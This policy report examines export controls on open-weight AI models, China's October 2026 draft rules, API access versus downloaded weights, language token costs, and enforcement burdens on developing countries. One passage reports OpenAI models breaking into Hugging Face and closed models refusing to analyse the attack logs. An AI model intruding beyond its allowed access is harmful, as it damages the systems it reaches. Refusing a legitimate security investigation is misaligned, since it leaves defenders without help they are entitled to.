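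Cheung and Wang report that by July 2026 the debate in Washington had moved towards banning open-weight models by country of origin. Such a ban would be aimed at Americans' use of Chinese models, but it could also affect Ugandans who download Qwen from Hugging Face, an American site, if the site had to remove the files. They would then have to download the model elsewhere, which would be inconvenient but probably not a serious obstacle while Chinese sites still offered it.

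### How China came to draft its own controls

China's government had been considering limits for months. In May 2026, at a discussion held by the Supreme People's Court, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed three levels of control. Developers would only have to register ordinary open-source technology. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Technology central to national security would, in principle, stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wanted a ban on publishing any weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

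In July, China's commerce ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release, according to CNAS (2026). About a week later, President Xi Jinping presented wider access to Chinese AI as part of China's offer to developing economies. Entrepreneur's *China Weighs Export Curbs on Advanced AI Models and Chip Designs* suggests that China could do both by continuing to promote its less sensitive models abroad while holding back the rest.

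### The draft of 16 October 2026

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. The official announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), places 23 of them in AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The rest are in biomedicine and solar power. The proposal would prohibit exports of 14 of the 40 technologies and require a licence to export the other 26.

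The prohibited class includes AI that writes and mutates malicious code. It also includes the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. AI that helps find software vulnerabilities would be restricted. An analyst quoted by the newspaper said the rules ban the export of "core" large models and require a licence for "important" ones. A crop-advice model would be neither prohibited nor restricted, but a successor to GLM-5.3 that was even better at finding software flaws might well need a licence.

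How a foreign user gets the model would matter as much as what the model can do. The table follows the explanation from China's commerce ministry, which Xie and Huang (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*.

| How a foreign user would get a Chinese model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or hosted software | Outside the controls |
| A light version running on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
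| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| New open release of restricted technology | Automatic licence |
| Restricted model on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence may apply |
| Restricted model installed on a foreign customer's servers | Export licence |

The ministry described automatic licensing as close to "export on filing", so for now it would hardly slow open releases. But releases would still need a licence, and officials could presumably stop granting it automatically. Automatic licensing also seems unlikely to help with anything in the prohibited class.

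Under the draft, a Chinese company could publish a restricted model worldwide with an automatic licence, but might have to wait for an ordinary licence to install the same model privately for a single ministry in Ghana. Governments that want a confidential copy of an unpublished model would therefore face tighter controls than those that download a public one. The draft also gives Chinese companies more freedom to sell API access than to hand over weights, which matters a good deal if such access is a poor substitute for a download.

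The ministry promised extra help with exports meant to build capacity in member countries of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July. Cheung and Wang compare the organization to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China also created to offer developing countries something before its rivals did. They quote a Chinese law professor, Zhang Huibin, who expects countries that take the models to "naturally accept" the standards that come with them. Joining might make it easier for a government to get Chinese models but harder to be one of the G7's trusted partners.

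### Registration and what has happened since

Companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies on 16 October, although the list was only a draft. They must report the recipient, the destination country, the intended use and the expected price. The rule also covers exports that were already under way. In ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a ministry spokesperson said the government wanted to learn about demand and guard against risks in the meantime.

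By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them for use abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Its source is a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, which had good reason to publicise a smooth start to the rules. Still, registration took six days at most, and registering is not the same as asking permission. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the weights of GLM-5.3 were also available to download that week. The exclusion for public technology should keep them outside the rules.

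The public consultation closed on 15 November. The ministries do not appear to have issued a final list by early December, and registration continues until they do.

### Whether China is closing the door

Publications from two American think tanks suggest China may become less open. Two weeks before the draft came out, Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, predicted that China's most powerful models would not stay freely downloadable. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* described a shift only as possible.

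The draft only partly supports this view. If the ministries had wanted to stop open releases, they could have required licenses for them without the automatic approval. They could also have acted sooner. Webster points out that the Chinese government could already stop its companies from publishing weights, so it must have found the risk of models like Kimi K3 acceptable. Moonshot AI uploaded Kimi K3's weights about three weeks after the first reports of the July meetings.

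China also has practical reasons to keep releasing open models. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that the country had only 5% of America's computing power, according to Cheung and Wang. Open releases let developers elsewhere improve Chinese models and help Chinese chipmakers adapt their chips to those models. These reasons would weaken if China caught up in chips, or if someone used a Chinese model in a serious attack on China.

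The October draft allows exports for now, but the government will know who is exporting what and has a legal category ready for any model it decides to keep in the country. Uncertainty about future access is itself a problem for countries that depend on these models. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* found that of the 40 government-backed language-model projects that disclosed their method, 23 used an existing open-weight base, at least in part. Not all of these projects are in developing countries or use Chinese models, but few could easily do without a foreign supplier.

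### Would an international body be better?

Supporters of a shared body can point to how little say other countries had in these decisions. The June order came by private letter. China published its draft and accepted comments by email, fax and post, but the ministry said it had consulted research institutes, industry bodies and leading companies beforehand, and did not mention foreign ministries or hospitals. A body that could demand reasons and hear objections would at least give other countries more say.

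A release authority limited to open weights would have had no power over most of these restrictions. The diffusion rule covered chips and closed weights, and the June order covered two hosted models. Only China's draft deals with publishing weights, and there an authority that sometimes refused releases would be stricter than a government that licenses them automatically. Since the authority's approval would not override a national veto, developers would have one more permission to obtain.

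The opposing argument, that the authority would only make two national vetoes look legitimate, is therefore hard to dismiss. Suppose the United States blocked a model and the authority later endorsed the decision. Nepal would still lack access to the model, and it would now belong to an institution that had approved the block. If the authority disagreed, the United States could ignore it, so the government that had the weights would decide in either case.

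Developing countries also benefit from gaps in national controls, and they could lose that benefit under an international authority that both the US and China obeyed. At present, when one supplier withdraws a model, the other has a commercial reason to offer a replacement, as Z.AI did within a day in June. Lawfare notes that Ethiopia needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to regain some bargaining power over its telecoms network. An international authority could cut off both sources with one decision. That is its purpose when a model could help make a pathogen, but if testers misjudged an ordinary coding model, developing countries would have no alternative supplier.

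Competition between the US and China does not guarantee that open weights will remain available. The strongest American models are closed, so a country that wants near-frontier weights already depends heavily on China. If China stopped releasing them, that country would be left with weaker alternatives. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that in September the two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI. If those talks ever turned to which models should be public, the two governments might decide without consulting other countries.

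An international body that covered only open-weight models and left the United States and China free to block foreign access would be worse for most developing countries than the present arrangement, unless it prevented some serious misuse that those two countries would have allowed. A body that could also question a sudden cut-off of closed models would have been useful to developing countries in June, even without the power to reverse it. The United States and China would first have to accept that scrutiny, and the American science adviser's warning to the Security Council against "global governance" suggests that the United States, at least, would refuse.

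## Whether guaranteed API access could replace downloaded weights

If a release authority refused to let a developer publish a model's weights, the developer could still sell access to the model through an API. Supporters of the authority could therefore offer developing countries guaranteed API access instead of the weights. An API may be better for a ministry that wants a chatbot next month and owns no suitable chips, but it is a poor substitute for downloaded weights at a clinic with an unreliable internet connection. The guarantee would also have to hold even if the provider's own government wanted to cut off access, since that government has the most power to do so.

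### What a government wants from a model

A government can also download open weights and run them on chips rented from a foreign cloud company. This gives it more control than an API does, but less than running them on its own machines would.

| What a government wants | API to a closed model | Open weights on a foreign cloud | Open weights on its own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | The provider or its government can end the service | The cloud company can end the service, but the user can move the files | Runs until the hardware fails |
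| Confidentiality | The provider handles every request | The cloud company holds the data, though encryption helps | Data can stay in the building |
| Adaptation to a local language | Only what the provider offers | Whatever the team can manage | Whatever the team can manage |
| Offline use | No | No | Yes |
| Inspection | Answers only | Weights and answers | Weights and answers |
| A fixed version | Until the provider retires it | Indefinitely | Indefinitely |
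| Price | Per token, nothing when idle | Rent, busy or idle | Machines, electricity and staff |
| Capability | The best closed models | The best open models | The best open models that fit the hardware |

API customers in Africa and Latin America may have to send their data to another continent. By default, Anthropic may route commercial traffic to selected countries in the US, Europe, Asia and Australia, according to its *Where are your servers located?*. Microsoft offers Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, in nearly all the countries it serves, but runs it only in the eastern United States and Sweden and does not let customers fine-tune it. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, can keep processing within one region or group of regions, but some models cost less per token if the customer lets data go anywhere, according to AWS's *Regional availability by models*.

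Confidential computing could help by keeping data encrypted in a machine's memory during processing, so the cloud company cannot read it. CNAS analysts want American exporters to offer it to countries that worry about sovereignty, according to Boston Global Forum's *CNAS Insight* (2026). The technology would make a foreign cloud safer for tax records, but the cloud company could still switch the machine off.

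An API can also refuse a task while working normally. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the leading closed models would not analyse the attack logs because their safeguards treated the investigation as hacking, so Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. Hrant Kostanyan, who describes the incident in the World Economic Forum article, works for a company that favours open weights. But a government's security team could easily run into the same problem, and a promise of uninterrupted access would not solve it.

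### Which countries providers leave out

OpenAI supports API access in most of the developing world, including Afghanistan, Somalia, Sudan and Yemen. Its list of supported countries omits eight UN members: Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria and Venezuela. Five of these, not counting China, belong to the G77. OpenAI warns that it may block accounts that use the service from unlisted places. This is not a problem for most developing countries today. The five omitted G77 members could still download Qwen, but an American guarantee of API access would probably exclude them.

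Some providers also exclude customers by ownership. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its restrictions to companies majority-owned by entities from countries such as China, wherever they operate, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reported. Companies had used foreign subsidiaries to get around the earlier rules, according to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). An African phone company with a Chinese majority owner could therefore lose access even if Anthropic supported its country.

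### How past cut-offs ended

In July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, mainly because the Russian company Rosneft owns 49.13% of it. Microsoft then suspended Nayara's email and cloud tools. Nayara asked the Delhi High Court to make Microsoft continue the services under their contract, and on 28 July the court issued notice to Microsoft (*Nayara Energy Limited versus Microsoft Corporation (India) Pvt. Ltd*, 2025).

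By the hearing two days later, Microsoft had restored the services. WorldECR (2025) carried Nayara's statement that the court had disposed of the petition in its favour. But the Delhi High Court's order, *Nayara Energy Limited versus Microsoft Corporation India Pvt Ltd & Anr* (2025), contains no ruling on the merits. The judge closed the case, left both sides' arguments open and allowed Nayara to file again. The case therefore gives other Indian companies no precedent.

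During the suspension, Nayara used basic email from Rediff, an Indian company, but Rediff could not recover the messages and files that Microsoft held, according to Outlook Business. A ministry that lost API access could also be unable to recover any records stored on the provider's servers.

Nayara's dispute with the German software company SAP took much longer. SAP's Indian subsidiary also suspended support in July 2025, and the Delhi High Court did not issue an interim order to resume it until 21 September 2026. Business Standard's *SAP must restore Nayara Energy services* (2026) reports that the contract gave Indian law priority over conflicting foreign rules. SAP argued that its German parent could face criminal liability, but the judge held that the Indian subsidiary could still provide support. The judge also gave weight to Nayara's role in meeting about 8% of India's energy needs,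 an argument that a district hospital could not make.

SAP had withdrawn support for the software, but Nayara still had the software itself. Nayara said it could not install updates for a change in India's sales tax, and it lost the keys it needed to modify SAP's code. A user of downloaded weights would also get no new versions if the developer stopped publishing, but it would not need keys to make its own changes.

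The Indian court could help because both suppliers had Indian subsidiaries. If a ministry bought API access from a company with no local office, a local judge would have nobody in the country to give an order to. Even a willing subsidiary could not run a closed model if the weights were in another country.

The International Criminal Court's experience is less clear. The United States imposed sanctions on its prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025, and he later lost access to a Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider, according to JusticeInfo. Microsoft's president said the company had never stopped serving the court. heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* describes a continuing dispute over who disconnected him. The court now plans to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source alternative, according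 to TechRadar's *The International Criminal Court is ditching Microsoft software*.

Being an American ally does not guarantee access either. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey point out in *Access is Not Safety* that the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO had had Anthropic's Mythos 5 for just ten days when the US order of June 2026 cut them off.

Services also fail by accident. In November 2026, a defect that had gone unnoticed since July caused a worldwide Microsoft 365 outage. By Microsoft's figure, over 80% of servers were down at the peak (Business Standard, *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage*, 2026). A ministry's own server might fail more often, but its failure would not interrupt every other ministry's service.

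### How many tokens a language needs

Providers charge by the token, and their tokenizers split text in some languages into many more tokens than the same text in English. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) compared 2,009 English sentences with professional translations into Indian languages. The table shows how many tokens each language needs for every English token. Sarvam 105B is an Indian open-weight model.

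| Language | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V4 | Sarvam 105B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 1.57 | 2.81 | 1.31 |
| Bengali | 1.72 | 2.03 | 1.21 |
| Tamil | 1.98 | 3.07 | 1.47 |
| Odia | 5.01 | 5.58 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 13.72 | 6.44 | 1.81 |

Sarvam's results show that most of this penalty comes from the choice of tokenizer rather than from the languages themselves. Changing the tokenizer requires the model's weights, which API customers don't have. Even with the weights, AI Singapore judged the change too disruptive when it adapted NVIDIA's model.

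Token counts vary just as widely among African languages. In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) found that GPT-5's tokenizer uses 1.35 times as many tokens per word for Hausa as for English, 1.54 times for Swahili and 7.36 times for Amharic. Amharic packs more into each word than English, so the per-word count overstates the extra cost of the same message. Comparing tokenizers on Amharic alone is more reliable, and Google's open-weight Gemma 4 needs only about a third as many tokens for it as GPT-5 does.

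Somide found no significant link across 15 African languages between how many extra tokens a language needs and GPT-4o's test scores. GPT-4o averaged 74% in Swahili and 37% in Wolof, though both languages need a similar number of extra tokens.

### What a ministry chatbot would cost

Arimbur and colleagues worked out the API bill for a support service with 100,000 chats a month. They assumed each chat in English takes 800 tokens of input and 400 of output, or about 4 million tokens a day for the whole service. On GPT-4o, the same service would use about 7.3 million tokens a day in Marathi and about 20 million in Odia. The dollar amounts below come from their prices of 5 November 2026.

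A self-hosted model costs about the same each month whether people use it or not, until it needs another chip. It becomes cheaper than the API above this volume:

break-even chats per month = fixed monthly cost ÷ API cost per chat

Suppose a ministry runs an open model of about 30 billion parameters on one data-centre chip, rented for $2 an hour, or $1,460 a month. If it also needs two extra engineers at $1,500 a month each, the total is $4,460 a month. These are round assumptions, and local prices could differ a lot. The last two columns give the break-even volumes for a service in Marathi.

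| API model | English, per month | Marathi, per month | Odia, per month | Break-even, chip only | Break-even, chip and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $600 | $1,089 | $3,004 | 134,000 chats | 410,000 chats |
| GPT-5 mini | $100 | $182 | $501 | 804,000 chats | 2.5 million chats |
| DeepSeek Flash | $72 | $216 | $402 | 676,000 chats | 2.1 million chats |
| Sarvam 105B | $38 | $53 | $54 | 2.8 million chats | 8.4 million chats |

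At 100,000 chats a month, the API is cheaper in every case if the ministry has to pay the engineers. Even the GPT-4o service in Odia, the most expensive in the table, would cost about a third less than the chip and staff.

A single chip may also be unable to reach the highest break-even volumes. To match Sarvam's price on chip rent alone, the ministry's machine would have to generate nearly 600 tokens a second around the clock. A busy national service might manage this with a small model, but most ministries get little traffic overnight. Adding a second chip, for peak hours or as a spare, would raise the break-even volume again.

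Buying the machine would not change the result much. If it cost $40,000, lasted four years and used $110 of electricity a month, the monthly cost would be about $940 instead of $1,460. With the engineers included, the break-even against GPT-4o would fall only from 410,000 chats to about 360,000, because staff account for most of the cost.

Self-hosting looks better for larger workloads on expensive models. Somide priced a service that handles a million queries a month, each with 1,000 words in and 1,000 words out. In Amharic, it would cost $1.35 million a year on GPT-5 and $49,500 on a hosted copy of Gemma 4. Somide used twice the GPT-5 input price that Arimbur and colleagues found, which inflates the GPT-5 figure by about 11%, but GPT-5 would still cost more than 20 times as much. The Gemma 4 figure is also for API access, though to an open-weight model.

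Any company with chips can sell access to a published model, and this competition probably helps keep the price down. If a release authority refused publication, only the developer and its chosen partners could sell access. A guarantee of access would therefore also need to limit the price, or the provider could honor it and still charge more than a poor country could pay.

Most API providers charge in dollars. According to Somide's figures, a dollar cost about 900 naira in January 2024 and 1,360 in June 2026, so a Nigerian user's bill in naira for the same service rose by about half. Sarvam charges in rupees, which removes the exchange-rate risk for Indian ministries. A ministry with its own machine is exposed to exchange-rate changes only when it buys or replaces equipment.

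These comparisons leave out quality. In *You cannot download a data centre* (2026), Reda Sadki, who runs the Geneva Learning Foundation, advises governments to measure the cost per successful task. A model that costs half as much per chat but resolves fewer than half as many cases costs more per resolved case.

### Chips, electricity and staff

Sadki thinks developing countries can still control their own models, but that most of them cannot gain control of the hardware. A ministry that moves from an API to downloaded weights will still buy its chips from abroad, probably from NVIDIA, and may run them in a foreign data centre. The supplier can refuse to sell more, and the American rule of January 2025 would have capped most developing countries' chip imports.

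Depending on foreign chips is less risky than depending on an API, because a chip keeps working after its maker stops selling to the country. The ministry would have years to find a replacement, while Nayara lost its email at once.

How easily a country can run downloaded weights depends heavily on the size of the model. A machine with one chip might draw about a kilowatt, which a small generator can supply. Kimi K3's compressed weights take up 1.4 terabytes, so holding them would require at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At $2 an hour per chip, that would cost over $26,000 a month. A country that needs an open model of this size would probably have to share a data centre with its neighbours.

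A ministry that hosts its own model may find staff harder to get than chips. Someone has to install security updates, watch for failures and restart the service at night. A ministry that hired two good engineers might lose them to a bank. Without such staff, an API would probably be more reliable than a self-hosted model, even with the risk that access is cut off for political reasons.

The best closed models are also months ahead of the open ones. This lead matters little for crop advice but could matter a lot for finding flaws in government software, which is why the EU's cybersecurity agency wanted Mythos 5.

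### What a guarantee could promise

The nearest existing idea is "assured access", under which the United States would promise other countries access to frontier AI in return for safety and security commitments. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, describes serious obstacles. Many governments do not see the United States as a credible long-term partner, and a bargain looks most likely with countries that have something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. A country may be able to use such leverage only once, because suppliers will then look elsewhere. Nepal would have little to bargain with.

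A written guarantee could combine several terms.

| Term | Who could break it | What the user would have left |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty promise of access | The supplier state | A diplomatic complaint |
| Ban on cut-offs | The supplier state, through sanctions or an export order | Possibly a claim for damages |
| Regional hosting | The provider or its government, by withdrawing updates or shutting the model down remotely | Its data, and chips that can run another model |
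| Weights in escrow | The trustee, or a government that forbids the deposit | A working model that slowly falls behind |
| Advance notice | A government that orders an immediate stop | Whatever backup it has prepared |
| Arbitration | The losing side, by ignoring the ruling | A ruling in its favour |

No supplier state is likely to accept a ban on cut-offs without an exception for national security, and the United States would have used that exception in June 2026. A tighter exception could require the government to give its reasons, limit any cut-off order to the dangerous ability and let the order lapse after a few weeks unless renewed. It could also require the provider to keep an older model running in the meantime. This seems feasible, since Anthropic's other models stayed available in June.

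American companies may not know what they are allowed to promise. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that the Trump administration has not published its framework for approving AI models, and that it is unclear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Regional hosting would put the model in a data centre in Nairobi or Jakarta, run by a local company under local law. Several countries could share the chips, and a local court would have a local company it could give orders to, as the Indian court did. But that company would need to have everything required to run the model, and the provider must not be able to disable it remotely.

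With escrow, the developer deposits a copy of the weights with a trustee, who may use it only if the service stops. If the trustee gave that copy to a ministry, the ministry might leak weights that the authority had judged too dangerous to publish. It would be safer for the trustee to run the model itself and sell access to affected users, though it would need chips ready in advance. The developer would also have to deposit the weights before any dispute, because placing them abroad may require an export licence, as it would for some models under China's draft controls.

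Ninety days' notice would be enough to move a simple chatbot to another model. It would be much less useful to a team that had spent a year adapting a closed model to Khmer, because the adapted version would remain with the provider. Speed matters most in arbitration. Microsoft restored Nayara's services within two days of the court's notice, but the SAP dispute took 14 months to reach even an interim order. An arbitrator could prevent a long interruption by ordering the provider to continue the service until the ruling, though the provider would probably still obey its own government first.

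A user such as a ministry can also protect itself against losing API access, without relying on a guarantee, by keeping an older open-weight model on its own disks. It would store the model with its records, instructions and training data, and test this backup every few months. Storage costs little, and the ministry would need to rent a chip only for testing or when the API failed. The backup would give worse answers, but no foreign government could withdraw it. This would work only if the international limits allowed older models to stay in circulation.

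Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey suggest that mid-sized economies build frontier models together, which would guarantee members access to their own models. They write mainly about Europe, which has roughly a tenth of the United States' operational AI computing power. Most developing countries could contribute much less, so they might be no more able to demand access from such a partnership than from OpenAI.

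### Which needs an API can meet

An API can provide more capable models than downloaded weights can, and it would also cost most individual ministries less. Regional hosting and confidential computing could make it private enough for much government work, and a contract could keep the model version unchanged for several years.

An API cannot work offline or let outsiders inspect the weights. It also cannot support the kind of adaptation that GoTo and AI Singapore do unless the provider agrees to train its model on billions of tokens of the customer's text and the customer accepts that the provider keeps the adapted model.

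A guarantee could protect a country from a provider that wanted to raise its price or drop a small market, but it could not reliably prevent the provider's home government from cutting off access. A tourism office could accept that risk, but a national payments system or emergency service would need a model it could run itself, even a weaker one.

Guaranteed API access would be a much better substitute for downloaded weights for ministries that use finished models than for developers who build on base models. If an authority refused a base model that GoTo wanted to adapt, GoTo's customers could still ask the model questions in Javanese through an API, but GoTo could not use the weights to build a better Javanese model.

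## What enforcement would require of developing-country governments

If a model's weights get out after a release authority has refused to approve it, someone has to stop people from sharing and using them. The authority could leave this to the few states that have frontier developers, and most developing countries would then have to do almost nothing. If it asked every state to help, Malawi might have to police local hosting companies, and perhaps private laptops, for copies of a model made in California. Experience with older agreements on weapons materials and money laundering suggests that many poor states could not do this, and that some would face serious consequences for failing.

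### From upload to use

A state could act at several points between the developer and the person who finally runs the model.

| Who has the duty | What they must do | What the state needs | How intrusive it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Submit the model and wait for a decision | A licensing law, and specialists who can test models or check others' tests | Low, as it affects few companies |
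| Hosting sites | Remove unapproved weights, including altered copies | A takedown law, an office to send notices and some technical advice | Fairly low, though mistakes would remove lawful models |
| Internet providers | Block sites that ignore notices | Blocking powers, courts to review them and network engineers | High, as it affects everyone online |
| Data centres | Refuse to run unapproved models | Rules on checking customers, and trained inspectors | Moderate for identity checks, high for inspecting customers' work |
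| Businesses and ministries | Keep unapproved models out of their systems | Purchasing rules and auditors | Moderate |
| Individuals | Delete their copies | A criminal law, and police with forensic tools | Very high, as it means searching private computers |

Only the duty on developers takes effect before copies exist. After that, the work gets harder at each step.

A hosting site can recognise an exact copy of a file by its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the contents. But changing one number in the weights or compressing the model to fit a smaller machine changes the fingerprint. To find altered copies, the site's engineers would have to compare the weights directly.

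Internet providers know even less, because most downloads are encrypted. A provider can usually see which site a customer visits but not which file the customer downloads. It could block Hugging Face to stop one model, but that would also cut Kenyan developers off from every approved model there.

In data centres, what a government could enforce would depend largely on what the company sells. A cloud company that offers ready-made models can act on every request that passes through its platform, as *Beyond Training* (2026) points out, but it has no control over weights that people run elsewhere. A company that rents out bare chips often doesn't know which models its customers run, and confidential computing would make this harder to find out. Most developing countries would have little to inspect so far. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a count of only 39 countries with public cloud regions,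 30 of which offer the chips that large models need.

A ministry can write a ban into its own purchasing contracts, but private firms are harder to control. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2025 survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using public AI tools their employer had prohibited. Enforcing a ban on individuals would mean searching for files that can fit on a memory stick, and most African police agencies already lack the forensic tools to investigate ordinary cybercrime. A government could also use the ban as a pretext to search a journalist's laptop.

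### Binding only the states with frontier developers

Because most frontier developers are American or Chinese, laws in those two countries and a few others would cover nearly all of them. Nepal would still lose access to any model the authority refused to approve, but it would not need testers, inspectors or a new law.

This arrangement would not stop every release. An employee could steal weights, or a developer could move to a state outside the agreement. A company in such a state could also train a similar model, perhaps by distillation. Once the files were public, a site anywhere could host them. Smugglers evade controls on physical goods too, and weights are much easier to move. American authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of restricted NVIDIA chips in eight months.

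Hosting for image generators can shift quickly. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) examines 23,947 models tailored to uses that the main hosting sites prohibit or restrict. About 41% had copies on more than one site, and 12% were still available after their original site had banned them. When one large site tightened its rules in April 2025, a mass move to an archive with no content policy followed the next day. Image models are much smaller than Kimi K3, so a refused frontier model might be harder to keep online, though a few determined volunteers could probably do it.

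Because of these leaks, a ransomware gang might well use a banned model from an obscure archive, but a Kenyan ministry would be unlikely to build a service on one. Developing countries could therefore lose the model's benefits while remaining exposed to its misuse, which would give supporters of the authority a reason to extend the duties to every state.

### Resolution 1540 and its checklist

The UN Security Council imposed a similar requirement for weapons in 2004. Resolution 1540 requires every UN member to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the materials for them, away from terrorists and other non-state groups. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* records that India objected that the Council was legislating for the whole world and asked, "who will monitor the monitors?" The paper also notes that the resolution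 does not require sanctions against states that fail to comply.

Only about 50 states met the six-month deadline for filing a first report, according to the Acronym Institute. By November 2025, 185 of 193 had filed one (1540 Committee, *Briefing to the Security Council*, 2025).

A country can submit a report without complying. The committee's experts fill in a checklist for each country, which at one time had 389 entries, according to the Arms Control Association. The checklist records whether a measure exists but not how well it works, and the committee avoids judging individual states, according to another article from the association. The researcher Sarah Shirazyan writes that countries report more than 145 measures on average. That would be a little over a third of the checklist if each measure filled one entry, but the two counts may not match, and some entries matter little to a country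 without a nuclear industry.

The Stanley Center's *Southern Flows* criticises the resolution for setting standards for all countries while providing few resources to meet them, and finds this problem worst in the global South. In 2025, 46 states and 20 organisations were offering help, but the committee received only five new requests. A United Nations meeting summary mentions a total of 33 requests from 24 states. Some governments may not have had the staff to work out what to ask for. Researchers surveyed the officials whom states had named as contact points, and only 34 of the 105 they reached replied. Many of those who replied found reporting difficult or were unsure of their role.

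Even planning can take a lot of work. Costa Rica held a first workshop on its national action plan in August 2025 and a second in April 2026. The second, which Germany paid for, brought together more than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and institutions, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. In Southeast Asia, only six of the eleven ASEAN members had export-control laws by March 2026, nearly 22 years after the resolution.

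### National laws against chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better guide because its secretariat, the OPCW, tracks which countries have passed the necessary laws. Since 2013 it has used a minimum list of legal measures for states with no chemical weapons and no chemical plants that they must declare. These states still need to define and ban the weapons, punish violations (including by their citizens abroad), control dangerous chemicals, report trade in them, allow for detailed regulations and name a national authority.

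OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) describes how far countries had implemented that article of the Chemical Weapons Convention by July 2025, 28 years after the Convention took effect. The figures rely on what governments report.

| Region | Whole minimum in law | Part of it | None, or no information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 25 | 11 | 16 |
| Asia | 38 | 11 | 7 |
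| Latin America and the Caribbean | 18 | 11 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Western Europe and others | 26 | 3 | 0 |

The number of countries with the whole minimum rose from 107 in 2013 to 130 in 2025. At that pace, the other 63 would need more than 30 years. Kenya and Sierra Leone are both in the last column, though each has a draft law. Kenya also signed the Nordic call on frontier AI and Sierra Leone endorsed the Paris declaration, so a government can sincerely support controls and still take decades to legislate for them.

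Keeping the laws current is even harder. In 2019 the Convention's members agreed to add chemicals to its most restricted list, and the change took effect in June 2020. Five years later, the OPCW could confirm that the change applied in only 82 of 193 states. Saskia Rietbroek, a sanctions specialist, describes similar delays when countries must add names from UN sanctions lists to national law. An AI authority might add models to its list several times a year, so a law that needed amending each time would always be out of date.

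### What money-laundering lists cost

Neither of these agreements punishes a country for being slow. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, is tougher. It publishes a "grey list" of countries with serious weaknesses in their controls. Foreign banks and investors become warier of listed countries, even though the FATF imposes no official sanctions on them. U4 Helpdesk's *The impact of grey listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* (2023) concludes that listing drives successful reforms.

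Estimates of the cost of grey-listing vary. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, found a large fall in capital flowing into listed countries. White & Case's *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing* puts the average fall at 7.6% of GDP, apparently from the same study. The figure seems to mean quarterly GDP, which is how The Shift News' *Malta’s foreign capital inflow could drop by €250m if greylisted* applied it.

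Lagarda and Verastegui Lira (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, tried to separate the effect of the listing from a country's other troubles and found a smaller fall of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. For a country with an annual GDP of $40 billion, that would be $130 million to $260 million. Countries recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss after leaving the list, probably because banks that had ended relationships were slow to resume them.

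A public list of countries that failed to control AI models could have an effect similar to grey-listing. Chip sellers and API providers might avoid a listed country to protect themselves, even if nobody told them to. Its clinics and software companies would then lose both the refused model and the alternatives to it. The trade restrictions that Trager and colleagues propose for uncertified states would go further than grey-listing, because members would have to refuse some exports from those states.

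A developing country could violate the limits without knowing it. Someone abroad could rent a server there and host banned models on it, and a government with a handful of cybercrime officers might not notice. A few governments might tolerate such sites for the business, but most poor countries that became hosting havens would probably do so unintentionally. Penalties would be a poor response when a government lacked the staff to act.

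### Which remedies have worked

The chemical-weapons record supports lighter duties for states with less to regulate. More states have completed the simpler tasks. Of 193 states, 192 have named a national authority, 153 have fully banned the prohibited activities, and 130 have passed all the minimum legislation. The OPCW also thinks that tailoring its help to each country has improved results.

Outside assistance has a mixed record. Samoa went from meeting part of the minimum to meeting all of it after the OPCW increased its contact with Pacific states. In the Caribbean, the Stimson Center arranged for lawyers and students to draft model trade-control laws for free. Those laws were not specifically for the Convention, but drafting help was available, and the Bahamas, Barbados, Haiti and Jamaica still have no chemical-weapons law. Only a few countries told the OPCW that they lacked the expertise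 to write one. Other reasons for delay included more urgent priorities, elections and staff turnover, which a grant for legal drafting does little to address.

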